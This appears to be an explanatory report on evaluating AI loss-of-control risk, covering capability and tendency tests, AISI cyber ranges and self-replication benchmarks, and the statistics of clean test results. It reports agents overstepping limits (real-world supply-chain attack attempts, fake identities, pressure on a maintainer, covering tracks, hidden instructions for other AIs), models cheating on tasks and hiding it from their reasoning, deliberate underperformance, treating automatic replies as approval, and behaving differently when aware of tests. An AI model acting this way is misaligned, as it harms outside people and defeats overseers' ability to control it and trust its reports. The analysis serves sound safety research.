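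To detect whether people are losing influence over the economy, a monitor would use the same measurements as social-impact research. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A large and lasting fall in either share would be a sign that the economy depended less on people. But incomes could be misleading, because people could grow richer through investments or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. A monitor would therefore also have to track who makes decisions. No standard statistic measures this, although researchers can look for some kinds of institutional drift in public records.

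The theory is much less certain than the statistics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity, investment and a working legal system. If institutions decayed badly enough, progress might stall before people lost their influence for good. Voters might also object long before the change was complete. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would weaken people's ability to organise, but how much they would weaken it is an empirical question.

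In an early study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might be weakening users' judgement. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

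Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which could still mean up to 1,500 in the sample. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users rated them higher than others. A company that relied on customer satisfaction for monitoring would therefore miss the problem or even make it worse. The study measured what happened in conversations, not whether people later lost control of their lives. Its findings fall far short of the civilisation-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

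A more immediate overlap concerns operators who stop checking a useful system. Many safeguards depend on a person approving an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

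Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Even so, one would expect fatigue or habit to cause such a decline over a session. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests people look more carefully at a few large decisions than at a long series of small ones.

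Experience may also change how people supervise agents without making them careless. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. This could be a sensible use of limited attention if dangerous actions look unusual, but an agent trying to avoid notice would make them look ordinary.

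Findings like these come from ordinary studies of people at work, but they are directly relevant to loss of control. If a developer's safety case assumes that a human reviewer will catch a dangerous command, evaluating the reviewer is as important as evaluating the model.

### The dispute over priorities

Critics of extreme-risk work object that it draws attention away from present harms and towards a speculative catastrophe. People already lose jobs, privacy or fair treatment because of AI, and researchers can identify them. Governments have limited money, expert staff and time for legislation, so a minister who spends a year on rogue AI may do less about discrimination. The critics also point out that predictions of catastrophe are hard to disprove, which makes it difficult to say when the work has received enough attention.

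Defenders of extreme-risk work reply that funding one field can't replace funding the other. Auditing hiring software and testing whether an AI agent will try to escape require different skills and answer different questions. Ending the escape tests wouldn't show whether the hiring software was fair, and fair software could still run on a model that nobody could stop. Defenders also point to how large and permanent the loss could be.

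Research on extreme risks and research on social impact have both had gaps in testing. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues found few tests for extreme harm, and Weidinger and colleagues found few or none for several social risks. Weidinger and colleagues did find 83 evaluations of unfair or offensive representation, but these covered only a small part of the problem. Their repository contained hardly any tests of audio and none of video.

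In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, recalled that the institute had at first focused on weapons and loss of control, and partly on social risks such as misinformation and bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had concentrated on security from the start.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute would study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing those through other programmes, such as a competition to develop remedies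 for bias and discrimination. He also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

The government chose which harms the institute would cover by whether they were matters of crime or national security. The new scope therefore included common harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as extreme ones, but it excluded bias. Loss of control remained within the institute's work, although Kyle gave it much less space in the letter than human misuse.

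The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change", as well as criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, objected to the closer partnership with the defence ministry's scientists. It argued that using frontier models for national security brings its own dangers, including weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

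The case partly supports the critics. Even if society can fund both kinds of research, a single institute has a limited budget and must set priorities, and this one publicly gave up its work on bias. Kyle said that others would cover it. But a competition for new remedies serves a different purpose from a government body that tests frontier models before release, and he didn't say how much money or staff the other programmes would receive. However, nothing in the letter suggests that the institute dropped bias because of fears about a runaway AI. Crime and national security featured far more prominently among the reasons.

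The two research communities have meanwhile moved closer together. Weidinger and colleagues argued that they had separated partly because one studied near harms and the other distant ones, and that recent advances were making this division harder to maintain. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 research agenda covers both kinds of harm. For mental health, they recommend real-world trials with gradual release, as in medicine. For child sexual abuse material, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. For loss of control, they want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, but the science needed to build them is missing.

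## What do tests look for, and what have they found?

Researchers test whether an AI system can carry out the separate steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and whether it takes any of them without being asked. They test for these steps because they cannot safely let a catastrophe begin.

### How researchers build an evaluation

To test whether an agent could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, a researcher first works out which abilities it would need. The agent would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, start a copy there, and keep the copy running when people tried to remove it.

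She then designs tasks that represent those abilities. In a closed network, a harmless file can stand in for the weights, and a spare virtual machine for a rented server. Each substitution makes the test safer but leaves something out. For example, a practice server has no owner who might notice a strange program on it.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's full ability through tools, prompts, time and computing power. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changed both how capable the models appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A model may fail a task only because it ran out of computing power. Researchers also often switch off the developer's safety filters, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failure, just like a task the model couldn't do.

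Scoring is easy when the task has a checkable result, such as a secret string stored on a protected machine. But the string doesn't show how the agent got it, and a model that exploits a fault in the test gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, meaning it took an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the US developer OpenAI, did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left it out of their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text they write before acting, so someone has to check the record of what the agent did.

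The last step is to compare the result with a threshold, which takes judgement because developers often describe thresholds in words. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and strengthened its safeguards with each launch after that. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model would reach the next level, "Critical", if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. No single score can establish whether a model can do either, so the company has to decide how closely a set of practice tasks resembles "many well-protected real systems".

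### Time horizons

A score of 60% on one set of tasks is hard to compare with 40% on another. METR tries to solve this with a measure called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

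A simple form of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. Take an invented model with a horizon of 4 hours and *k* = 1. It completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The four hours refer to the person's working time. The model itself might finish in ten minutes.

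The relevant point on the curve depends on the purpose. A company that wants to hand over routine work may care about the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is only an hour in this example. For a dangerous task, a much lower success rate can be enough. If each attempt at a sixteen-hour task succeeds 20% of the time, and failures have no consequences and go unnoticed, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

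AISI tracks a similar measure for narrow cybersecurity tasks. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also reported that success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. By May 2026, AISI had found that the doubling was speeding up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every four months, for example, would multiply it by eight.

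A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. Tasks that a program can score tend to have clear instructions and a definite end, whereas much real work depends on things nobody wrote down. The method also stops working when a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, because its success rate never falls to 50% and researchers can only give a lower limit. Adding longer tasks is slow because people must first do them to measure how long they take, which for a week-long task means a week of work.

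### Simulated networks

Breaking into an organisation takes many connected steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack from first access to a final goal. AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms.

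One early range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish an AISI simulation from beginning to end, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. The agent starts without login details and must gain administrative control of the research section.

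AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

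The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and although automated protection ran on the simulated machines, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it saw, and that larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results.

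Twelve successes on the same network show that a model can reliably beat that network, but not how well it would do on others. Evidence from elsewhere is less dramatic. Irregular, a private company that tests models' security skills, set GPT-6 Astra to work on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into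 some share of British company networks by themselves.

Zero Energy tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched off, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public can do with the model today. They may better indicate what people will be able to do in the near future. In 2026, AISI found that recent models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters, as the test did.

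### Abilities needed for self-replication

AISI also built RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI system would need to make and maintain copies of itself. The tests split replication into a series of smaller tasks, so researchers can see progress on each one before any model can do them all. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* includes a shorter test of the same kind, with separate tasks for finding the agent's files, retrieving the weights, copying them to another machine and starting the program there.

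A model's average score on separate jobs can overstate its chance of completing all of them. A model that succeeds at each of four jobs 80% of the time has an average score of 80%, but it completes the whole chain only about 41% of the time if the jobs are independent. If it can never do one of them, such as paying for a server, it never completes the chain, whatever its average. But if a person helps with that one job, a model that seemed harmless in the test could be dangerous.

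Other tests cover related abilities. In March 2026, AISI introduced a benchmark for whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from other systems. In April it described an agent that worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it, who one of the operators was and when some of the research had taken place, even though AISI had taken precautions to hide these details.

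AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models had behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, but seven months later AISI could no longer say this.

### The test of July 2026

A tendency evaluation usually gives a model an ordinary goal and an opportunity to misbehave, then counts how often it does. AISI's most striking evidence about tendencies came instead from a test designed to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Its staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in total, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

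AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently as a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

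The agent also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. One agent posted public offers to work with others on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. A member of the public opened some of the harmful code but, suspecting what it was, used an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, though it said harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

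AISI noticed only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour its staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, so the earliest actions may have gone unnoticed for three days. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring.

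According to AISI's figures, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would take such action, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and others built on what it had left behind.

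It is also debatable how much the agents were disobeying. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but didn't tell them how they could use the internet. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the exercise was fictional. Still, agents behaved similarly in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Confusion about the rules alone doesn't explain why an agent would cover its tracks when someone objects, although believing it was in a game might. The test shows that agents can behave this way without being asked to, but not how common this would be elsewhere.

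AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, programs that monitor a model's activity and block anything that looks like an attack. In ordinary public use, the classifiers might have stopped these actions early. But they are separate from the training that shapes how the model itself behaves, so switching them off let researchers see what the model tends to do when it isn't blocked. This also matters for staff inside AI companies and for trusted testers, who may use the models with fewer safeguards than customers have.

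### The simulation of September 2026

AISI then designed a test using what it had learned from past incidents. This time it simulated everything, including the software projects and their maintainers, so no real system was at risk. AISI again turned off the cyber classifiers. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

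After July, unclear instructions were an obvious explanation, so AISI reworded them to confine the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked for permission. Asking protects nobody if the model treats any reply as approval, though a developer might see the request as a good sign.

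Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it, which AISI considers the main weakness of the result. The attacks could have been more frequent as a result if the model treated them as harmless, or less frequent if it expected to be watched.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. An article by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes another OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

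Both sets of results could be accurate. A model can learn to respect limits in situations like those in its training and still break them when a hard task offers an unfamiliar way around them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model behaves better, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A model's tendencies depend partly on the situation, so a buyer who sees only the 0% or only the 29.2% would be badly informed.

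### Reading ability and tendency together

AISI's percentages for September mix tendency with ability, because a model has to try an attack and also succeed before it counts as completed:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate of each attempt

A less capable model can look well behaved simply because its attacks fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models are equally inclined to attack and each tries in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in 73% of its attempts and the other in 16%, they complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, which is close to the real results for Astra and Sol. But AISI also saw more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from Astra, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

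A monitor therefore needs both results, and the four combinations call for different responses:

| | Rarely acts against its operators in tests | Often acts against its operators in tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability to cause great harm** | Little immediate danger. Test again when the model gains new tools or a successor arrives. | Attempts fail or do little damage. Study the cause now, before a stronger model behaves the same way. |
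| **High ability to cause great harm** | Guard against misuse, and check whether the good behaviour continues in unfamiliar situations. | The most dangerous combination. Restrict access, contain the model or stop using it until the cause is clear. |

GPT-6 Astra is uncomfortably close to the bottom right. It completed unsanctioned attacks in more than a quarter of AISI's simulated runs, and it solved Zero Energy every time it finished. Neither test comes close to showing that it could cause a catastrophe, and both tests left out the classifiers that the public version has. But a monitor who looked only at Zero Energy might worry mainly about criminals using the model, while someone with only September's result might assume that the attacks were clumsy.

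*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November 2026, tries to turn this kind of joint reading into a number. It breaks motive, capability and the evasion of monitoring down into 13 aspects:

- Motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a preference for AI over people, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).
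- Capability covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Evasion covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of the monitor.

The researchers measured these behaviors with 29 sets of tasks. To test for self-preservation, for instance, they found dilemmas on which a model always gave the same answer, then changed the dilemmas so that this answer threatened the model's survival and counted how often it switched. To test for deliberate underperformance, they gave a model a harmless test twice, once after telling it that a high score would prevent its release, and measured how much its score dropped.

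Each aspect gets a score from 0 to 1. The researchers average the aspects within each group to get *M* for motive, *C* for capability and *E* for evasion, then multiply:

loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

With *M* = 0.4, *C* = 0.7 and *E* = 0.4, the score is their product, 0.112. If any of the three is zero, the score is zero, which reflects the idea that a capable model shouldn't cause this kind of failure if it has no harmful motive or if a monitor always catches it. Averaging within the groups is harder to justify. A model that scores 0.9 for sabotage and 0.1 on the other four evasion aspects gets the same *E* as one that scores 0.26 on all five, though the first may be much more dangerous.

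The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. On average they were good at recognising their situation, including whether someone was monitoring them (0.71), but much less inclined to underperform on purpose (0.18) or sabotage the monitor (0.21). Some Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had motive scores 18% to 33% higher when they were allowed to reason before answering.

To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers compared it with failure rates in the 400 long simulations described earlier. These covered 20 scenarios, such as retraining a model on harmful data or shutting down a rival agent to free up memory. Across the 13 models, the correlation between overall score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual combinations of model and scenario, it fell to 0.57. Squaring these figures shows that a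 straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation in the first case and 32% in the second. The score is therefore much better for ranking models overall than for predicting which one will fail in which situation.

The correlation is based on only thirteen models. If they were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. But five are versions of Qwen and two come from DeepSeek, and models from the same developer tend to share data and training methods. If the number of independent cases is closer to eight, one for each developer, the lower end of the interval falls to about 0.33. A positive relationship is still likely, but its strength is very uncertain.

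The simulations also resemble the tests they are meant to confirm. The same team designed both, and built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion on its own list. A model that readily adopts a harmful motive when its instructions supply one, as these scenarios did, will tend to score high on the short tests and fail in the long simulations, whatever it would do without such instructions. The correlation can support using the short tests to decide which models to study more closely, but a score of 0.12 doesn't mean a 12% chance of losing control, since none of the simulations was a real loss of control.

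An experiment with one Qwen model gives some further evidence that the measurements are useful. The researchers trained it to do better on the motives where it had scored worst, and its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but harmed its general performance more. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model, failures fell to 22%.

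The 13 models are also older than those in AISI's July and September tests, and the relationship may not hold for stronger models. In a fairer trial, researchers would measure newer models first, publish the predicted ranking, and then run the models through scenarios written by someone else.

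## How much does a clean test result prove?

A failure in a test proves that the failure can happen, but a clean result is harder to interpret. The model may be safe, the test may have been too small to catch a rare fault, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

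(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a model that passes 1,000 clean runs could still fail in up to 0.3% of runs, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a million daily sessions. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million runs, or about one every ten days at the same scale, would take about 30 million clean runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 30 million runs would cost about $5 billion.

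A test that finds failures gives more information about the failure rate than a clean test, which sets only an upper limit, even after 1,000 runs. In AISI's test of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%, with the upper end about three times the lower.

A small test can also come out clean by luck. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested the model on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Had Apollo stopped after 400 runs, it would have had about an even chance of seeing no falsified labels. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the rate under those instructions could still be as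 high as 0.015%, or 150 runs in a million.

### Why more runs may add little

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same faults. If a tester runs each of 20 scenarios 50 times, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the 1,000 runs amount to only 20 observations. The upper bound is then about 14%, not 0.3%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of runs is

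*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 50 and *r* = 0.1, the 1,000 runs are worth about 170, and the bound is 1.8%.

OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a honeypot nearby, a system outside the task that they could attack to get the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI cites a 0% result like this one as evidence that Astra is its most aligned model. But the honeypot test used only two planted services, so repeating it would give more information about how Astra treats those two and very little about its behavior elsewhere.

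Shared faults can also cause many failures at once. A model might behave well for months until a software update creates the situation that triggers a fault, and then fail in thousands of sessions on the same day. An average daily failure rate would not reveal this risk.

Real use also differs from the test. OpenAI's system card gives counts for two versions of the instructions in AISI's September simulation. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer that tested only the clearer wording would have measured a rate 30 times lower, and customers won't always write clear instructions.

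To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex. Both models wrote a new last turn for each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor found no sign of a broader misaligned plan in either model. Even if it misses nothing, that result is consistent with such plans appearing in up to 55 of every million tasks.

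The replay revealed serious failures in a model that had scored perfectly on some narrower tests. But OpenAI's employees probably use Codex differently from its customers, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary, so one that nearly always refuses a request may still comply once in many thousands of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of compliance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or directly calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

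Much of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a large deployment will include worse ones than a small test did. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate from them, using the branch of statistics that engineers apply to extreme floods. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability they expect for the worst of *n* queries, their forecast has the form

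−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *A* and *c* come from fitting the ten worst cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

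The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of model, test size and deployment size, 72% came that close. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they falsely reassure the developer.

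Even with a margin of error of a factor of ten, developers can use a forecast to distinguish a failure they should expect next week from one they may never see. It is less clear that the method would work for loss of control. Jones and colleagues also applied it to power-seeking, self-preservation and models moving their own weights elsewhere, with fairly accurate results, but they used multiple-choice questions. An agent that works for days can fail in many more ways, and running it thousands of times to estimate a small probability would be very expensive.

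The forecasts also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but attackers change their approach when an attack fails, and customers find new uses for a model. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the near misses may disappear along with the failures, and the forecast will be too low.

### Test awareness

Test awareness is a system's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought. In Apollo's assessment, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because the assessment lasted only three days.

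More realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested but don't eliminate it. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, so test awareness occasionally appears during real work too.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness much more often than earlier models. Researchers look for unspoken awareness by examining a model's internal activity for patterns associated with thinking about tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 6.5% of turns showed only internal signs of awareness,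 while the model voiced awareness in 1.1%. If these figures are right, counting only the model's remarks would miss most of the turns with signs of awareness.

Another approach is to ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a record came from a test, such as whether the output seemed meant for a user or for someone scoring it. The researchers calculated how often each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model scored highest.

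The mix of records affects these scores and can change the ranking, because all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues think direct questioning gives an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. But this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. The scores also measure only whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it acts differently when it does.

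Good behaviour is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would be less likely to show it. An unsafe model that recognises a test might behave as well as a safe one because it adapts to being watched. If a model recognised a random half of 20,000 clean runs, a tester could discard those, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour would only double. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Ordinary work seldom gives an agent an easy chance to do something catastrophic, so the tests that matter most for extreme risk may also be the easiest to recognise.

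Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't fully explain clean results. When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. He also notes that the method worked better on spoken awareness than on unspoken awareness, so the experiment may understate the effect. The model may also check whether a request is a test as part of recognising misuse, in which case the same caution would protect real users.

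### Weak tests of ability

A reassuring result in a capability evaluation means that the model failed to do something dangerous. If it fails ten independent attempts, its chance of success on each could still be as high as 26%. Even a thousand failures prove little if the testers did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities. Li and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their own field, where questions chosen to suit one model gave underestimates of how well other models could recognise tests.

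A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. A low score therefore can't by itself rule out an ability, though the result doesn't show how often this would happen without such an instruction.

Tests also lose value when they become too easy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability, and the company worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

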